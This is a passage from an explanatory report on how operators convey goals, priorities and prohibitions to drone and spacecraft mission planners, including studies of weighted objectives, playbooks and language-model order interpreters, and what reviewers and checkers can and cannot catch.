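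Whether the drone should ask also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. If the operator would notice a wrong turn and could reverse it at a total cost of 4, guessing has an average cost of only 1.2, and the drone should act without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in a method that asks only when asking has a higher expected value than acting. On household planning tasks, the method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a program trained to ask questions on those tasks, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than a program that always asked. However, language models played the users, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people. Some mistakes on a flight also can't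 be corrected, such as letting a sentry see the drone.

The formula applies only if the operator is certain to reply. If the reply gets through with probability *q*, the question in the first example saves 3*q* on average. Asking uses 2, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above two-thirds. Rizzo and colleagues simulated unreliable communication between a central controller and two survey aircraft that reported the areas they couldn't finish. As more messages failed, the controller reassigned fewer areas and the aircraft covered less ground.

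An operator who supervises several drones also has limited time, so a question from one may delay an answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can save the operator's time by searching for the information itself, and can keep working while it waits for an answer. The drone's options therefore depend on when the report arrives. If the drone is at the farm, it can ask and then wait for the answer while flying to the pass, a leg that takes three minutes and carries a 2 per cent risk. If it is already at the pass, it has to circle there until the answer comes or start on the most dangerous stretch of the route without one.

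Tests with language models suggest that it matters to be selective about asking questions. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed information from long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the most questions of the models tested. Being able to ask raised its success rate on one set of programming tasks by 22 percentage points to 91 per cent, but on two other sets of tasks it gained less per question than any other model. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is missing or ambiguous, but would do little to stop agents from breaking constraints, so a planner that can ask about the purpose still needs limits on its actions.

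The planner's choice of question also matters. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) points out that people state goals based on what they believe about the machine, and may leave out part of what they want. In its example, a person gives instructions for paying a bill but wants the payment scheduled for a later date on a credit card. An operator asked "Do you still want the photograph?" may say yes out of habit. "What do you need the photograph for?" takes longer to answer but is more likely to reveal that the patrol has already supplied the information.

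## How operators set goals and leave the means to the planner

An operator who knows what a photograph is for also needs a practical way to instruct the planner and to change those instructions in flight. Nobody can steer four aircraft by hand at once, so an operator who supervises several has to leave most routes and speeds to software. The operator can direct that software by assigning tasks, choosing from a set of named plans, changing the planner's weights, or by accepting, rejecting and editing the plans it proposes.

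### Assigning tasks instead of steering

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which volunteers supervised four simulated vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a drone with rotors, a boat and an armed drone. The first three searched for tanks and boats and followed the ones they found. An operator could create a task, such as searching one corner of the map, and the software decided which vehicle would do it and how it would get there. Only the operator could identify a target as hostile, friendly or unknown, or approve a weapon launch.

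The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves in a kind of auction in which they bid for tasks, whereas in the auction that Preece and colleagues tried, missions bid for aircraft. Each vehicle picks the set of tasks that would earn it the highest reward, and its bid for a task is the amount by which that task improves its plan's score. The vehicles then exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. They repeat these two steps until no two vehicles claim the same task.

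Suppose a picture is worth 50 points, minus one for every extra minute of flying. One drone needs 10 extra minutes to photograph the mill and another needs 25, so they bid 40 and 25, and the first drone wins. The ford is close to the mill, so the first drone needs only 5 more minutes to photograph it too and bids 45. The second needs 15 and bids 35, so the first drone gets both tasks. This saves flying time, but both pictures now depend on one drone getting through, and the bids don't account for that risk unless the score does.

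Each vehicle works out its own bids on board, so the vehicles can carry on if they lose radio contact with the operator. But the operator can't assign a task to a particular vehicle. An operator who dislikes the result has to create new tasks and let the vehicles bid again. One participant complained of having to "trick it into doing things".

### Choosing from a playbook

Many missions involve the same tasks in much the same order, and listing them each time is slow. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, propose an alternative based on a sports team's playbook. A coach only has to name a play, because the players already know roughly what it involves. For this to work with software, the operator and the planner need a shared model that breaks large tasks into smaller ones.

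Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by combat drones. The operator first chooses one of three plays. The "airfield denial" play already specifies that the drones have to fly in, attack and fly out, and that they may also have to suppress air defences. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and leave everything else to the software, including the choice of aircraft, or open the first part of the play and specify whether the drones fly in together or dispersed. The operator can continue adding detail in this way, down to the simplest actions that the drones' control software can carry out. A workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections.

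Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each with its own duty for whoever receives it. The examples here are for the bridge.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What the planner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Headquarters knows whether trucks can cross | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Photograph the bridge and return | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
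| Things to avoid | Don't fly over the village | Avoid them if possible, or report that it can't |
| Things required | Pass over the farm on the way | Include them if possible, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | Going unnoticed matters more than speed | Find the plan with the highest value |

The prototype accepts only plans and requirements. The software treats "airfield denial" as the name of a task rather than a goal, and the duty to follow a plan applies "regardless of outcome". If a storm had already made the runway unusable, the planner would still arrange an attack on it. Miller thinks the software could accept goals after a slight change to the shared model. The model would have to record what each task is for as well as how to do it.

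He illustrates priorities with a different system, which allocates capacity on a battlefield communications network. A commander might give requests for weather information a value of 0.2, but 0.8 if they come from a particular reconnaissance task. The software applies the most specific rule that fits. Commanders at different levels can disagree, so each also states how to combine the values. If a senior commander's rule gives a request 0.5 and a junior commander's gives it 0.7, the software can average them to 0.6 or treat the senior value as a ceiling. A similar rule would help when two units want different things from one drone, although someone still has to decide whose purpose matters more.

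Miller concedes that neither system had yet been rigorously tested with human operators, and that delegating to a poorly matched subordinate can cause more work than it saves. Clare and colleagues report that a version of the Playbook worked in an experiment, but suspect that a fixed set of plays is too restrictive for missions that change unpredictably.

### Reviewing and editing a proposed plan

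In the MIT system, a button flashes green when the planner finds a plan that scores at least 5 per cent better than the current one. The operator then sees three diagrams side by side, for the current plan, the proposed plan and a working copy. Each shows how much of the map the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out. The operator can accept the proposal, reject it or edit the working copy.

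To edit the proposal, the operator drags in a task that it leaves out. The planner looks for a plan that includes this task, and the diagram changes to show the effect on the others. If the vehicles are too busy, there may be no such plan. This helps operators who can't say what a task is worth but can recognize a bad trade. If adding the ford means dropping both the mill and the quarry, an operator can decide against it without assigning a value to any of the three.

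But a reviewer can judge only what the display shows. These diagrams show areas and tasks, so a plan that takes a drone past a sentry looks the same as one that doesn't. The 5 per cent rule also relies on the planner's score, so the button wouldn't flash after the patrol reported trucks on the bridge. The operator can open the comparison at any time, but first has to realize that the report matters.

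Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler that Howe and colleagues developed for the US Air Force's satellite control network. It recommends plans even when none can meet all the constraints. The user picks the best one despite its violations and then corrects it, for example to fit in an emergency request. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Howe and colleagues considered it difficult to write down a person's complete objective beforehand.

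People and software can also swap roles. *The MMP* describes a mission planner for helicopter crews that alerts them only when their behaviour looks suboptimal, so the crew stays responsible for the mission. What looks suboptimal depends on the planner's objective, so a crew that takes a roundabout route to hide its interest in a bridge might get a warning about wasted fuel.

### Preferences and permissions

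The MIT system can also let operators change the objective during a mission by selecting from five priorities:

- **Area coverage:** the vehicles search as much new ground as possible. They ignore searches that the operator has requested and stop following known targets.
- **Search and loiter tasks:** they carry out the requested searches, and the armed drone circles where the operator wants it.
- **Target tracking:** they follow as many known targets as possible.
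- **Hostile destruction:** the armed drone attacks hostile targets that another vehicle is tracking.
- **Fuel efficiency:** they fly more slowly and refuel less often.

Operators can only turn each priority on or off. Clare and colleagues avoided sliding scales because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little. A selected priority has a weight of 1.0 in the planner's objective, and an unselected one usually has a weight of 0.05, so it still counts a little.

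In a simplified version with only two priorities, suppose the operator has selected tracking but not coverage, so coverage has a weight of only 0.05. Plan A tracks 80 per cent of the targets and covers 20 per cent of the area, so it scores 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.81. Plan B tracks just as many targets and covers 60 per cent of the area, so it scores 0.83. Plan C tracks 78 per cent and covers 70 per cent, so it scores 0.815. The planner chooses B, because the small weight on coverage rewards using spare time to search. It would also choose C over A, giving up 2 percentage points of tracking for 50 of coverage. An unselected priority therefore still counts as a preference, and the planner will give up a point of tracking whenever it gains more than 20 points of coverage in return.

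Hostile destruction is the exception, because its weight falls to 0 when the operator deselects it. With a weight of 0.05, a plan that included an attack would score slightly higher than an otherwise identical plan without one, so the planner would schedule attacks whenever the armed drone had no higher-scoring task. Clare and colleagues set the weight to 0 to prevent the software from planning attacks without the operator's permission. Unlike the other four priorities, hostile destruction therefore controls whether the planner may schedule a task as well as how much that task counts.

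A weight of 0 isn't always enough to forbid something, because it only removes the reward for doing it. Suppose there are four targets and the vehicles can follow three, so they track 75 per cent of the targets. If the armed drone destroys one of those three, the vehicles can follow all the remaining targets, and the share rises to 100 per cent. A planner that looked far enough ahead could choose an attack to improve its tracking score. This can't happen in the MIT system, which gives the armed drone attack tasks only if the operator has selected destruction. That rule is a separate constraint, and permission to attack should depend on it rather than on the weight.

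The single switch also ties permission to importance. Selecting destruction permits attacks and makes them as important as anything else the operator has selected, so an operator can't permit attacks while ranking them below tracking. A separate switch for permission, with a weight that applies only when the switch is on, would solve the problem.

Under Miller's scheme, the planner must avoid forbidden actions "if possible" and report if it can't, but the scheme doesn't specify whether the planner may go ahead after reporting. It probably may if the commander would merely prefer not to disturb a village, but if the drone has no permission to cross a border, it should wait for an answer or turn back.

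### Thirty operators with changing orders

Clare and colleagues divided 30 participants into three groups of ten. The first group used a fixed objective that they couldn't change. The second could select one of the five priorities at a time, and the third could select any combination. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions with ten moving targets, which the software hid until a vehicle found them. In one mission, the orders were to track all targets and destroy the hostile ones throughout. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

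| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible. Tracking is a low priority. Don't destroy any hostile targets. |
| 5–10 | Search the southeast and southwest, and as a second priority track known targets. Don't destroy any hostile targets. |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets. |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

The kind of control made no significant difference to overall performance, measured by area searched, targets found, time spent tracking them and hostile targets destroyed. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. With ten people in each group, a typical comparison of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

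The groups did differ on other measures. To test situational awareness, the experimenters sent operators questions about the mission by text message and checked whether they correctly reclassified unknown targets after receiving new information. They also timed some replies to measure spare attention. The table compares operators who could select any combination against the other two groups. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the kind of control had no effect, and 0.05 is the usual threshold for significance.

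| Any combination, compared with | Fixed objective | One priority at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating of performance | Higher (*p* < 0.001) | Higher (*p* = 0.008) |
| Own rating of confidence | Higher (*p* = 0.001) | Higher (*p* = 0.011) |
| Reclassifying unknown targets | More accurate (*p* = 0.003) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.342) |
| Answering questions | More accurate (*p* = 0.057) | More accurate (*p* = 0.013) |
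| Replying to a message after about four minutes, changing orders | Faster (*p* = 0.001) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.703) |
| Targets found in the first five minutes, changing orders | No significant difference (*p* = 0.823) | Fewer (*p* = 0.02) |

Clare and colleagues describe the advantage over the fixed objective in answering questions as significant, although its p-value of 0.057 is just above the threshold. They also tested many measures, so one or two of the weaker results may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the ratings, but the ratings don't show that the plans were better. Operators who could select any combination thought they had performed better, but their measured results were about the same as those of the other groups, and they were no more satisfied with the planner's plans. Ratings may also depend on the kind of work. In *Human-in-the-Loop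 User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) found that trust developed differently depending on whether the task was objective or subjective.

The operators limited to one priority did best when the orders had a single aim, finding more targets than either other group in the first five minutes of the changing mission. However, they changed the objective 28.3 times on average, compared with 12.4 for those who could select any combination. The orders for minutes 10 to 15 may explain why. Tracking was the first priority and attacks only the third, but to permit attacks these operators had to select destruction, which lowered the weight on tracking to 0.05. Four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

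Three operators in the group destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare (2010), in his master's thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, attributes these violations to the limit of one priority. The later paper says this is likely but also mentions inexperience and insufficient training as possible causes. The pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence that the kind of control affected violations. If it had no effect, the chance that all three violations would occur in this group is about 3 per cent, and the chance that all three would occur in any single group is about 9 per cent.

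The system required the operator to select destruction and approve the launch before an attack. Both safeguards relied on the same person remembering the same order. The group with the fixed objective had only the approval step, with no switch for destruction, and none of them broke the rule. A second safeguard would be more useful if it did not depend on the operator's memory, for example if the command centre could lock the switch whenever its orders forbade attacks.

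The orders seem to have influenced the search more than the controls did. Participants found 11 per cent more targets in the mission with changing orders, whichever control they used. Clare and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new orders guided participants or only reminded them of their task.

The participants were 21 years old on average, and only one had served in the military, although an earlier experiment with the system had found no difference in performance between people with and without military experience. The simulated sensors never missed a target or raised a false alarm. Such errors would make real missions harder. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) also reports outdoor flight tests, in which uncertain conditions and vehicle failures affected how well such a system worked. The orders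 stated priorities without giving reasons, so the experiment tested whether people can pass on priorities set by someone else, which is easier than working them out from a mission's purpose.

### Six operators with goals of their own

A 2007 experiment by Forest and colleagues, described by Clare and colleagues, suggests that operators who can change the planner's objective may pursue goals that nobody gave them. Six participants planned attacks by several drones on targets with known values and risks. Some versions of the software let them change the weights on five factors: total target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximize target value and minimize time.

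Judged by value and time alone, participants made the best plans with a version that didn't let them change the objective. Yet they rated the version that gave them the most control highest. Forest and colleagues concluded that participants had probably considered other factors, such as risk and distance. In later discussions, participants confirmed that they had decided for themselves how much risk to tolerate.

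Suppose one plan reaches targets worth 90 points in 60 minutes with a 30 per cent chance of losing a drone, and another reaches targets worth 85 points in 65 minutes with a 5 per cent chance. The first is better on both stated goals, but many people would choose the second. If the commander forgot to mention losses, choosing the second plan corrects the omission. But if the commander has already accepted the risk because the targets threaten a town, that caution works against the mission's purpose. The scores are the same in both cases, so they don't indicate which one applies.

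The study had only six participants, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. If each person's results with two versions of the software are compared, a simple test of which version each did better with reaches the usual level of significance only if all six did better with the same one. The participants also planned in advance. Each search took 20 to 30 seconds and the whole process could take up to 15 minutes, so they had more time to add their own considerations than an operator has in flight.

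Clare and colleagues also cite Thomer's (2007) thesis, *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*, in which participants steered an algorithm that planned routes for military aircraft attacking targets. Thomer designed the controls and displays to help people trust the software only as far as it deserved. The design significantly affected trust and the algorithm's performance, and in some cases improved the final plans. He concluded that operators needed still more information to judge the algorithm and its solutions properly.

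Neither Forest's experiment nor the one by Clare and colleagues measured whether a plan served the commander's purpose. A study could do this by giving all operators the same orders, telling only half of them the reason for the orders, and scoring the plans by whether they achieved what the commander wanted. It could also include a few orders that no longer serve that purpose, to see which operators notice.

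### Drawing priorities on a map

More recent work lets operators show the planner what they want without choosing weights. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) tested such a system with ten public safety experts (median experience 13.5 years), who directed a drone in a simulated search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres of mountains. The experts could outline areas on a tablet and attach phrases such as "go inside", mark points to visit or avoid, and rank features such as trails and streams. The software used these inputs to estimate how valuable each 100-metre square was to the operator, and a route planner could add these values to its own reward.

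Ray and colleagues compared their method with one that infers the operator's priorities from complete example routes. Their method's estimates of experts' ratings for 21 places had less than half the error of the other method's, and it took about 2 seconds instead of 14. But when the experts chose between pairs of routes, its choices matched theirs only 57 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for the other method, a difference that wasn't significant. A map of priorities that looks right to an operator can therefore lead to routes that the operator would reject.

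The experts gave the system an average usability score of 73 out of 100, where 68 or more is above average, and one said it let them be "more of a searcher than a pilot". Of the ten statements on the questionnaire, the one about feeling very confident using the system scored lowest. One expert revised the inputs 17 times and still considered starting again. Nobody flew the resulting routes, so the study doesn't show whether the system would help find people sooner.

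On one map, the method based on example routes treated a prohibition as a preference and sent the drone through a keep-out zone to follow a trail. The new method kept the drone out of the zone, but it also passes the operator's wishes to the route planner as values, which a large enough reward elsewhere could outweigh.

The experts expressed the same assignment in different ways. The scenario sent them to the southern valley because another team was already searching the northern one. Several outlined the southern valley and chose "go inside", one chose "don't go inside" for the northern valley, and another marked the northern valley as a no-fly zone. The algorithm treats these inputs the same way, but they could require different routes. The drone must stay out of the northern valley if the other team has a helicopter there, but could safely take a shortcut through it on the way home if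 the team is on foot.

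## Turning written orders into plans with current software

Although the experts in the search exercise had a tablet with a fixed set of phrases, they described the same assignment in several ways. A commander writing an order in ordinary language has far more choice, and route-planning software can't use the order until someone translates it into an objective and limits. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do part of this translation.

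### From an order to a route

Suppose a commander writes: "Photograph the bridge piers before 16:00, so that we know whether trucks can cross tomorrow. Stay away from the village. Take the safest route." A language model could turn this into a list.

| Item | What the order contains |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn whether trucks can cross tomorrow |
| Task | Photograph the piers |
| Objective | Least risk |
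| Limits | Arrive before 16:00, stay away from the village |
| Left open | Aircraft, take-off time, height, distance from the village |

A checker, an ordinary program with fixed rules, then looks for contradictions and impossible requests. If the drone can't take off until 15:45, the checker would reject an order to fly through the valley, because that takes 19 minutes. The actual order doesn't specify a route, so a conventional planner searches for one. It picks the route by the farm and the pass, which takes 13 minutes and gives the drone an 87 per cent chance of getting through. Finally, a person compares the plan with the order and either approves the plan or sends it back.

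The checker can't catch every mistake. If the language model turns "before 16:00" into "after 16:00", the valley route becomes acceptable, and the planner chooses it because the drone has a 97 per cent chance of getting through. The drone then arrives at 16:04, too late. The plan passes every check and scores higher than the correct one, so the reviewer can't detect the error from the score. The reviewer has to compare the list with the order, which is only possible if the software shows the list as well as the route.

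### Leaving unstated items open

A language model may also fill gaps in an order with guesses, which later steps would treat as the commander's wishes. *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpreter designed to avoid this. The software plans how one spacecraft approaches and inspects another, but the arrangement would suit aircraft too. The language model fills in a form with fields for priorities, constraints, manoeuvres, durations and positions. It may enter only what the command supports, and it marks the rest as unspecified. Later steps complete the unspecified fields but can't change the others.

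In one example, an operator tells the spacecraft to drift towards the target, spend one orbit near it and then withdraw to a position ahead of it. The operator ranks saving fuel above observing well and allows five orbits in total. The language model enters the three manoeuvres, the one-orbit stay, the two priorities and the time limit. It leaves open how long the first and last manoeuvres take and exactly where the spacecraft should be after each one.

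A conventional search then fills these gaps. It uses a graph of five regions around the target and 13 kinds of manoeuvre. The graph allows 466 sequences of two or three manoeuvres, and with five possible durations for each manoeuvre, there are 49,350 plans. The search discards plans that contradict the form, and a trained program estimates how well each remaining plan would do. The search then ranks the remaining plans by the operator's priorities, with a small tolerance on each so that a trivial saving in fuel doesn't outweigh a large difference in observation. In the example, it chose 2.5 orbits for the approach and 1.5 for the withdrawal, which together with the stay use the full five orbits.

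The last step calculates a trajectory that keeps the spacecraft outside a safety zone around the target, even if the spacecraft loses control and drifts for a whole orbit.

To test the interpreter, Takubo and colleagues first filled in the correct form and then used templates to turn it into an English command, so they had an exact answer to compare against. They used one set of 100 commands to develop the instructions for the language models. A second set had new missions in the same styles of wording, and a third had new missions in the clipped style of radio messages. The table shows how often each interpreter got the whole form right.

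| Interpreter | Development set | New missions | New missions, radio style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 92% | 92% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Terra is a large model from OpenAI. The other two are small enough to run in about 10 gigabytes of memory, so a vehicle could carry one and interpret new orders without a link to a data centre. The small models got most individual items right, but one mistake makes the whole form wrong. If a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each of six items right, it will get the whole form right only 74 per cent of the time.

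The fixed rules did better than both small models on familiar wording but worse on radio messages. A unit that always uses the same template for its orders may therefore not need a language model.

At 98 per cent accuracy, the software still misreads one order in 50, and real orders are probably harder to interpret. The templates produced only commands that had a single correct reading and used manoeuvres the software supports. They didn't include orders that contradict themselves or refer to an earlier flight.

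### What the checker catches

Takubo and colleagues' software checks each form for missing fields, unknown terms and inconsistent times. For a few common patterns, such as an approach followed by a departure, it also compares the form with the words of the command. If it finds a mistake, it can send the form back to the language model with an explanation. Allowing up to two corrections raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct forms on the development set from 75 to 88 per cent. Allowing up to five did not raise it further, because most of the remaining incorrect forms were valid but had the wrong meaning, such as "after 16:00".

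Such mistakes can remain in the finished plan. With the fixed rules and the radio messages, the software produced a workable trajectory for 85 of the 100 commands, but only 60 of those trajectories matched the command. The other 25 were physically possible and met the safety rules but carried out the wrong mission, so a simulator that tests only whether a plan can be flown would pass them all.

Takubo and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B fill in several forms for each command and then pick the best. The set included the correct form more often when the model produced more forms, but going from three to five didn't help the model choose it. An operator might choose better. If two forms differ only in whether the deadline is "before" or "after" 16:00, a person who knows why the commander wants the photographs can quickly tell which is right.

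The form and the graph were important for the large model too. When GPT-5.6 Terra received only the command and the physical situation and had to propose times and positions itself, it rarely produced what the operator had asked for. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model often reached its length limit before giving any answer, as it did on 69 of the 100 radio messages. When it had the form and the graph but had to complete the whole plan in one step, it interpreted far more of the commands correctly. Its trajectories still matched the operator's priorities less well than those from the conventional search.

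The form has no field for the reason behind a command. If an order says "so that we know whether trucks can cross tomorrow", this kind of interpreter can use that clause to work out what the rest of the order means, but it can't include the reason in its output. Any later step that needs the reason has to get it from the original text or the person who wrote it.

### Starting from the purpose

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, start from the purpose instead. Their system is designed to take vague instructions, such as "Place the apples where they belong", for robots that sort and stack objects on a table. One language model rephrases the instruction and asks questions until the user confirms that its interpretation is correct. If the robot can't do what the user wants, the model is supposed to report this.

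A second model then divides the confirmed purpose into "missions", each weighted by importance. A third writes a formula for each mission's urgency, which is zero once the robot has completed the mission and rises the further the robot is from completing it. The formulas therefore give the robot no reason to continue a completed mission, which is what the drone at the pass needed when the patrol reported trucks on the bridge.

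However, the formulas can use only what the robot perceives, so a drone would still need a way to receive such reports.

The user also confirms the purpose before the second model chooses the weights. Suppose an operator confirms "photograph the bridge without attracting attention", and the model gives the photograph a weight of 0.8 and concealment 0.2. The operator has not approved those weights and may not discover them until the drone circles the bridge in full view. For a flight, it would be safer to show the operator the effect of the weights, for example by displaying the resulting plan next to the best plan that keeps the drone hidden.

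### Language models that write the plan

In *OrbitTAMP*, the language model interprets the order, and separate software makes the plan. In *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models also write the plan. The system takes a commander's intent in ordinary language and produces a timed list of actions for simulated bombers and fighters that must destroy a defended command centre.

The work passes through four stages. A "Pathfinder" suggests several routes, and an "Analyst" estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time. A "Planner" then assigns actions to the aircraft, and a "Validator" uses fixed rules to check the plan for faults such as impossible timing or too little ammunition. If the plan fails, the Planner gets a description of the fault and repairs the plan.

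Huang and colleagues tested the plans in a two-dimensional simulator in which hits depend partly on chance. The attacking aircraft had to follow the plan exactly, so the results reflect the plan and not improvisation during the fight. They report that their system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent over a single language model that writes the whole plan in one step. This gain is relative, as the success rate rose from 72 to 86 per cent. Average losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33 aircraft.

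If each rate comes from 100 runs, the number given in the paper's appendix, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 70 comparisons, so the gain is probably real in this simulator. But all the runs use the same battlefield template and kind of target, and repeating a fight with different random hits doesn't show how well the system would plan for a different order.

Dividing up the work did not by itself improve the plans. Without the Pathfinder, the success rate fell to 65 per cent, below the single model's 72 per cent. It was 73 per cent without the Planner and 77 per cent without the Analyst. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on a separate route-finding step, which conventional planners have included for decades.

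The opponent in this comparison was also the weaker of two. Huang and colleagues built a stronger one by training a language model to predict where the most important aircraft will go, so that the defence can respond in advance. Their system succeeded in 61 per cent of runs against this stronger opponent, compared with 49 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the other language models they tried. A commander who saw only the result against the weaker opponent would expect about one attack in seven to fail, rather than nearly two in five.

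The tests don't show whether the plans reflect what a commander wants beyond destroying the target. Each plan's score combines success, losses, ammunition and how closely the aircraft kept to their planned paths, but the weights don't come from the order. The full system also took about 10 per cent longer than the single model to destroy the target. Huang and colleagues prefer a slightly slower but more reliable plan, which is reasonable when timing doesn't matter, but not when the target is about to move.

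They also compared three rankings of seven plans, by a language model that read them, by human experts and by the simulator. The experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in swapping the first and second plans. The language model ranked fourth a plan that the simulator ranked sixth, because the plan looked sensible as written but led to severe losses. The experts' closer agreement with the simulator supports having people review plans, although seven plans is a small sample. The simulator's ranking may not be a reliable standard either. Another table gives success rates for seven plans labeled with the same numbers, and the plan numbered the same as the simulator's last choice succeeds most often, but it isn't clear whether the two tables cover the same plans.

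### Does it help to name the goal?

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026) offers some evidence on whether software plans better when it keeps its final goal in view. Ekne had four language models play 32 games of Risk against one another. In this board game, players conquer territories, and a model won by holding 65 per cent of them. Before each turn, the model had 90 seconds to write a plan, which Ekne saved. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 games, GPT-5.1 won 6, Claude Opus 4.7 won 4 and Kimi K2.6 won 2.

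Ekne analysed 946 turns, in some of which the plan named the final goal, for example by mentioning how many territories the player still needed. Players gained an average of 5.189 territories on those turns, compared with 4.080 on the others. Ekne cautions that this comparison doesn't prove that naming the goal caused the difference.

First, the comparison is largely between Gemini and the other three models. Gemini named the goal in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 per cent, Kimi in 1.4 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. If Gemini is better at Risk for some other reason, naming the goal will look useful even if it isn't. Suppose one model always gains 5.2 territories per turn and names the goal in 60 of its 100 plans, while three others always gain 4.0 and name it in 6 of their 300. Naming the goal has no effect on play in this example, yet turns with the goal average 5.1 territories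 and turns without it average 4.1. That gap is almost as large as the one Ekne found.

Second, Gemini named the goal more often when it was already doing well. It did so in 39.8 per cent of plans when it held fewer than 10 territories, 69.9 per cent when it held 10 to 19, and all of them when it held 20 or more. Players with more territories usually get more troops and can conquer more. A strong position could therefore lead to both large gains and plans about winning.

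In another of Ekne's experiments, four models wrote plans, but the same cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the moves for all of them. This time the Gemini planner won 8 of 32 games, a quarter, and the differences between the planners were no larger than chance would explain. If Gemini's way of planning had been its main advantage, it would probably have kept more of its lead. But 32 games could easily be too few to show a moderate difference, and one of the other planners was a newer model than in the first tournament.

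A better test would have the same model play saved positions from many games, each one twice, once with an instruction to name the goal in its plan and once without. Since the model and position would be the same both times, any consistent difference would come from the instruction.

Even a clear result wouldn't show whether a planner needs to be given the purpose, because all four models had access to the goal of Risk. The study compares plans that mention that goal with plans that don't, whereas a drone's planner may have no access to its mission's goal. The goal in Risk also never changes and is easy to measure, unlike a commander's goal of finding out whether trucks can cross.

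### Translating a plan for an autonomous aircraft

Military trials have so far given software narrower roles than these experiments do. On 10 September 2026, the US Navy demonstrated Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) during an exercise off California. People first set the aircraft's roles, timing, authorities and limitations in the Navy's existing planning software, AVweb reports. CAMP then translated these settings into a format that an autonomous aircraft could use. An MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone from General Atomics, stood in for future autonomous aircraft. It flew from the company's base near Palmdale for a simulated battle, according to *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), a press release reprinted in Seapower Magazine.

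This kind of translation is easier than interpreting a written order. People have already decided what the aircraft should do and entered it in fixed fields, so the software doesn't have to interpret a phrase like "stay away from the village." The Navy wants CAMP to work with different aircraft and control systems. Without a common format, a staff with five types of drone would have to translate the same plan five times and could make a mistake each time.

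Ceder (2026) writes in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* that the plan told the aircraft what to do and when. In the terms used for Miller's playbook, this is an instruction to follow a plan, not to achieve a goal. Of the four kinds of information, authorities and limitations come closest to the commander's intent because they specify what the aircraft may decide for itself and what must not happen, but they don't include the reason for the flight. If somebody else completes the task first, an aircraft with only these four kinds of information has to wait for new orders.

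The Navy's aims for CAMP go further. When it chose General Atomics for the project in April, they included rules of engagement, which govern when forces may use weapons, and "AI decision thresholds", according to Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026). Such a threshold could be the confidence level the software must reach before it acts without approval. Like a delegation envelope, it should be stricter for more serious actions.

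Captain Todd Keith, who manages the programme, said CAMP can reduce the burden on operators. Neither AVweb nor Ceder reports how much time CAMP saved or whether the translation contained errors. The demonstration shows that a plan can get from the Navy's planning software to an aircraft and that the aircraft can carry it out, but it didn't test whether the plan was good.

The contents of the plan become more important when the operator can't reach the aircraft. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, described an earlier flight as its first mission by a fully autonomous aircraft beyond the remote-control operator's visual range. Shield AI, the Navy's partner in that work, makes software that can fly drones when communication with the pilot is compromised. Once an aircraft loses its radio link, staff can't tell the software what an instruction was for, so it has to rely on what they entered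 before take-off.

### Proposing options or supplying information

In its DASH experiments, the US Air Force has tried giving software a larger role, having it propose courses of action and rank them by the commander's intent. Software can list options much faster than a staff can, but somebody still has to check them, and how long that takes depends on how many are usable.

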